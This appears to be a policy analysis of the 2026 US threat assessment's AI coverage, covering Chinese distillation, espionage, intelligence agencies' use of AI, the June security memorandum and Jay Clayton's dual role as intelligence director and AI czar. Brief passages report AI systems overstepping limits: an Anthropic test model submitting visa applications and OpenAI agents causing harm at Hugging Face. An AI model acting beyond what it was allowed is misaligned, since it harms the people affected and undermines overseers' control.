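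These two answers are hard to reconcile, because if Chinese models routinely learn from American ones, self-reliance is at best part of the explanation. The charge of a double standard is more persuasive. The commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. However, many Chinese models are open-weight, and building on one with its developer's permission is different from using false accounts to evade a ban.

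On the day of the advisory, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." A model trained only to imitate another will rarely surpass it, but a developer can distil from several models and then improve the result by other methods, such as training it on problems with checkable answers. Bessent himself seems less than certain, as he warned in other remarks reported that day that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this".

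The agencies recommend that American companies watch for suspicious patterns, share what they learn, and "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers so that the copied data are worth less. Altering answers is clever but risky, because a company that suspects the wrong customer will give worse answers to someone who has paid for good ones and has no way of noticing. This is a real danger in the grey market. American companies do not serve users in China, and Lawfare reports that professors, students, software developers and hobbyists use the same transfer stations as the distillers. Identity checks are not enough because, by Lawfare's account, intermediaries forge documents and, if that fails, recruit real people in poor countries to complete the verification in person.

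In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted in May that the government's plan would frighten China's AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had argued in April that models built on such "fragile foundations" might prove unreliable as defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That would apply to future models, since better defences cannot remove what a finished model has already learned.

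### Spies and the hearings in Congress

The 2026 AI page also does not mention espionage against AI companies, which is an older problem. The 2025 edition reported that Chinese entities were involved in up to 80 per cent of American economic espionage cases as of 2021. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

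On 25 June 2026, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on China that a Chinese campaign combining hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment had played a large part in China's economic and military rise. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

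Some witnesses and lawmakers at the June hearing objected more to the proposed measures than to the account of the threat. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that they argued sweeping measures against students, researchers and property owners of Chinese descent, or against private Chinese companies, would weaken American security. "We should use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer," said John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice.

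The argument is particularly strong in AI, because American laboratories employ so many researchers who trained in China. If suspicion drives them away, China gains their skills without theft. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics complained that it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects.

Broad measures such as screening a laboratory's staff by ancestry would also miss much of the problem, because distillers work from abroad through rented accounts. An insider could steal model weights, but the obvious precaution is to limit how many employees of any background can copy the files. The November chip rule has meanwhile loosened the law by removing an export classification for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had introduced. Stealing weights is still a crime, and the government had not been enforcing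 the Diffusion Rule anyway, so companies remain mostly responsible for protecting their weights.

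## The intelligence agencies' own use of AI and their part in AI policy

The intelligence agencies also use AI themselves. The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment says it lets analysts "rapidly make sense of immense datasets". Since October 2026, the director who publishes the assessment has also led the White House's work on AI policy.

### What analysts use AI for

By 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using Osiris, a chatbot developed at the CIA, according to the Associated Press. Osiris writes annotated summaries of unclassified material and answers questions about them. In 2025 Gabbard said that AI tools had checked files on President Kennedy's assassination for secrets before their release, far faster than people could have by reading every page. The agencies have also used Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. Analysts using the Maven system review images that an algorithm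 has already marked.

These examples support "rapidly" better than "make sense". Software clearly reads faster than a person, but a summary is useful only if it includes the document that matters. None of these accounts indicates how often the software missed something. A fair test would be to give two groups of analysts the same old files about an event whose outcome is now known, let only one group use AI, and compare their judgements. The agencies may have run such tests in secret. The 45 per cent rise that CIA director John Ratcliffe reported in March was in intelligence collected about technology, so it does not measure results achieved with technology.

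### How a model can change an analyst's judgement

Unlike a satellite, a language model proposes explanations as well as supplying information, so it can affect an analyst's judgement before the analyst has formed one. If an analyst asks why a Chinese company has stopped publishing its models' weights, and the language model offers three commercial reasons, the analyst may weigh all three carefully and never consider that the government secretly ordered it to stop.

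Models also write fluent, confident prose whether or not they are right, and a reader in a hurry may give it too much weight. They tend towards the most common interpretation, whereas intelligence work depends on people who argue for unpopular ones. If several agencies consult the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence, because they may all be repeating its mistake. Junior analysts could also develop less judgement, since they learn it largely by arguing over drafts with experienced colleagues and will do less of this if a chatbot fixes the draft first.

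Agencies could reduce these risks by marking which passages came from a model, recording the prompts and comparing several models. After a failed forecast, they could also check whether AI contributed to the error. Directive 203 already requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, and readers have much the same reason to know when the main hypothesis came from a model. The agencies do not say on the AI page whether they used AI to write the assessment.

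So far, concerns about the agencies' use of AI are based mostly on how analysts work, not on measured harm. But the claimed benefits also lack measurements, and the agencies are under orders to expand their use of AI quickly.

### The June order to move faster

President Trump signed those orders on 5 June 2026. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) connects them with a growing view in the White House about the pace of the security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaces an earlier memorandum on AI and tells the agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It gives the Director of National Intelligence several jobs, most of them shared with the Pentagon or other departments:

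- **Buying.** Change procurement so that agencies can quickly obtain the best models from several suppliers.
- **Training.** Develop a curriculum that teaches staff what current AI can and cannot do.
- **Testing.** Submit standard methods for evaluating AI systems used in national security.
- **Protecting companies.** Set up partnerships with willing AI companies to secure their technology, including against distillation.
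- **Watching other countries.** Give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States, including foreign "AI governance and policies".

The deadline for the first four was 120 days, or 3 October. The fifth has no deadline.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum names no company, but this wording closely matches the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic. For the intelligence agencies' own systems, the director must order an end to contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year.

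### From Gabbard to Clayton

Gabbard resigned in May, according to *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Lotz and Curi, 2026), which gives no reason for her resignation. She left the following month. Trump chose Jay Clayton to succeed her. Clayton was the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan and had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Members of both parties praised his qualifications, but he avoided saying at his confirmation hearing who had won the 2020 election, and the Senate confirmed him with no Democratic votes.

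At that hearing, on 15 July, Clayton told the Senate Intelligence Committee that economic and national security were "synonymous". He wanted intelligence assessments to give more weight to the economic effects of events, according to IANS's *Trump Intelligence nominee puts China's economic challenge, AI in focus* (2026). He named China, Russia and Iran among the main adversaries. He called AI "a game changer" that brought opportunity and danger, and said this was a reason to get a firm grip on it.

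Clayton also recalled cases of people trying to divert restricted chips to China, and said that intelligence agencies should work closely with the departments responsible for commerce and technology. But later that month he said the US and China could still work together "on the world stage economically", according to The Star's *Trump intelligence pick to play ‘helpful’ role in agreeing economic strategy* (2026).

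His remarks on AI were broader than the assessment's and no more specific, but they showed that he considered closer contact between intelligence and economic policy part of the job.

### What the White House role involves

On 4 October Trump named Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred term for AI. The week before, Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord under which they would largely police themselves. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

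The group first met on 15 October and divided up the work, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026):

| Official | Other post | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Leads the group; runs the working group on the accord with the National Cyber Director |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief | System for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents |
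| Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Law enforcement and responsibility |
| David Sacks | Co-chair of the president's science council | Study of AI risks |

The powers announced so far would not let Clayton license a model, fine a company or stop a release. He said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), and Trump has called the accord only "morally binding". NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that Congress has passed no broad AI law that they could enforce. This restraint is deliberate, since the Wall Street Journal had reported before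 the announcement that the group would prevent "overregulation", according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

The task force has nevertheless warned companies that it will not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, the official building the reporting system, called Anthropic "hostile" in the memorandum behind the company's supply chain designation. A company in that position may hesitate to report a mistake that the law doesn't require it to disclose.

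The task force has no rules to enforce, so Clayton's strongest leverage over the companies comes from his other job as director. The June memorandum requires him in that role to end certain contracts, and a company that ignores the task force could have reason to worry about its sales to the intelligence agencies. The president also listens to him, which may matter more than formal powers.

Clayton's background suits the administration's approach. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that officials expect outside audits and direct reports to company boards to restrain AI companies, because false statements in them can have serious consequences under securities law. Clayton used to regulate securities, and that experience may help explain his appointment as much as his intelligence post does. By 19 October he had received "mostly positive marks" in Washington, according to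 *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026).

### One official in two roles

Under US law, national intelligence should be "objective, independent of political considerations", and Directive 203 bars analysts from shaping their judgements to support a policy. Neither rule forbids the director to hold a second job, and in October Clayton also became White House AI czar. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the role as involving broad domestic discussions of technology and economic policy. Clayton will therefore oversee the official judgement of the AI threat and also help decide how to respond.

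Both sides of the present argument can cite Sherman Kent, the CIA analyst who wrote about words of probability. In a 1949 book on strategic intelligence, he argued that intelligence officers must be close enough to policymakers to know what they need, but not so close that they lose their objectivity.

The main argument for the double role is coordination. Curi describes an administration divided between officials who favour some oversight, such as Bessent and Wiles, and those, such as Sacks and Michael, who fear that new rules will slow American companies. She reports that Clayton is expected to bring them together as he does the intelligence agencies. Clayton argued at his hearing that intelligence should work closely with the departments that handle commerce and technology. He also knows the classified evidence on foreign AI, while a policy chief from industry might know little of it.

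The reforms that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 are a partial precedent. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* says the commission wanted a National Counterterrorism Center that would combine strategic analysis with operational planning, because the separation of agencies had helped the attackers. But the centre's plans were to "follow the policy direction of the president and the National Security Council". Combining analysts and planners in this way goes less far than putting the head of intelligence in charge of a policy group.

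The other half of Kent's advice is a fairly strong argument against the double role. Curlee charged before Clayton's appointment that firings had taught analysts to keep silent. The double role gives them another reason for caution if their findings would reflect badly on a policy their director has defended. Kupor told Axios that on the need to win, "there is no daylight between the president and anyone else". Such agreement is normal for a White House policy team, but an intelligence director sometimes has to tell the president that a policy isn't working.

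Two cases illustrate the conflict. Clayton has said publicly that no American should think a pause in AI development is "a good strategy", because other countries would carry on. It is for intelligence analysts to judge whether China would carry on, and how fast. If they concluded that Beijing would accept a mutual pause, they would undermine their own director's argument. Similarly, the June memorandum asks the director to analyse foreign AI rules that threaten American competitiveness, while his task force considers what rules Americans should have.

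A third difficulty is that AI companies might shape what they tell Clayton, because he can influence their contracts and now needs them to cooperate with a voluntary accord. The agencies learn much of what they know about attacks that use AI from Anthropic, OpenAI and their competitors.

The objections seem stronger than the case for combining the jobs, at least for the assessment. Clayton can coordinate officials and bring them secret evidence without controlling what the analysts publish on AI. He could leave the AI page to the National Intelligence Council and let it print dissenting views. No public evidence shows that he has altered a judgement, but readers of the next edition will have little way to tell whether he has, because the last edition's AI page recorded no disagreement.

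### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly held hearings. In July the House Intelligence Committee examined how the agencies had changed since 2001. Benjamin Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technology was advancing faster than government institutions could adapt, according to IANS's *China, AI reshape post-9/11 threat landscape, US security experts warn* (2026). He added that private companies were driving it, which left the government less able to understand or shape it. Frank Cilluffo, a specialist in homeland security, said AI would leave less time for decisions and make sophisticated weapons easier to obtain, a subject on which the March assessment had taken no position.

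Buchanan's point applies to the assessment. Analysts who study a foreign missile programme usually know more than the public, but those who study AI may know less than the companies, whose best models are not yet on sale. Hiring and training can help, which is presumably why the June memorandum orders both.

The same committee, under leaders from both parties, published its review of the 9/11 reforms in August. It covers the commission's 41 recommendations, especially those on intelligence, such as a single director and stronger congressional oversight. In their opening letter, the members write that intelligence must reach policymakers in time whether a threat comes from terrorists, hostile states, hackers or criminal organisations. Leaving AI off that list is defensible because all four can use it, but the list then omits AI systems that cause harm without anyone ordering them to, as OpenAI's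 agents had done at Hugging Face in July.

The next edition of the assessment is due on 1 February 2027, and Clayton will probably have to testify about it in public. His task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so its term ends on 12 February. If both are on time, he will present the threat and the proposed response within two weeks of each other. Members of Congress could usefully ask which analysts disagreed with the AI page, and whether anyone on the task force saw it before publication.

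### Whether the assessment changed policy

In April, Kozlowskyj predicted that the assessment would probably lose influence over the following year, because its emphasis on technology clashed with the administration's cuts to research spending. She also thought it "very likely" that the assessment would draw Congress's attention to chip manufacturing and investment in AI. Her first prediction depends partly on reading the assessment as a call for more investment. The agencies only describe the importance of AI and chips, so a government can agree with the assessment and still cut research budgets.

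Several AI policies did follow the assessment, but the order of events says little about cause:

| Date in 2026 | Policy | Purpose or reason given in public |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Memorandum on AI in national security | Past bureaucracy, dependence on single suppliers and competitors' progress |
| 4 October | AI task force | Keeping the American lead and protecting Americans' interests |
| 19 November | Rule on chips in data centres abroad | Closing a way round existing restrictions |

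The memorandum is the best test because it covers the same subjects and came less than three months later. Its public text never mentions the assessment, but it claims that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", which the agencies had not alleged in March. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may cite secret analysis. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), gives "surging demand" as a reason for faster adoption.

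The memorandum shows more urgency about deploying AI than the assessment does. In March the agencies advised reducing the risks of autonomy before military and intelligence uses of AI were "broadly deployed". In June the president wanted the best models made broadly available at once, while allowing four months to prepare standard methods of testing them. He also required that the systems be reliable and controllable, so he had not rejected the agencies' advice.

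The task force has more obvious origins. NPR notes that it followed public warnings from technology leaders, including that AI could go rogue. The break-in at Hugging Face had also occurred that summer. By October, Trump had called fears that AI threatens humanity a hoax, according to Lotz and Curi, although his previous intelligence chief had told Congress about machines that might act against Americans' interests.

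Later attention to chips in Congress also does not confirm Kozlowskyj's second prediction. Lawmakers had argued about chips for years before March 2026, and the measures under discussion in December concerned exports, not domestic factories. A bill or committee report that cited the assessment as its reason would be better evidence.

White House policy may also have influenced the assessment. The assessment follows the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy, so where it agrees with later policy, both may reflect what the White House already wanted. Senior officials also receive classified briefings throughout the year, so they have little need for a public document to learn about Chinese AI.

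Kozlowskyj's first prediction therefore looks right so far, though her forecast runs until April 2027 and her explanation is doubtful. She also thought the assessment's loss of influence would raise questions about how much influence the intelligence agencies have over White House decisions. Their director has more influence over those decisions now than he did in April, but he gained it as a policymaker, which does not mean that the analysts are getting more attention.
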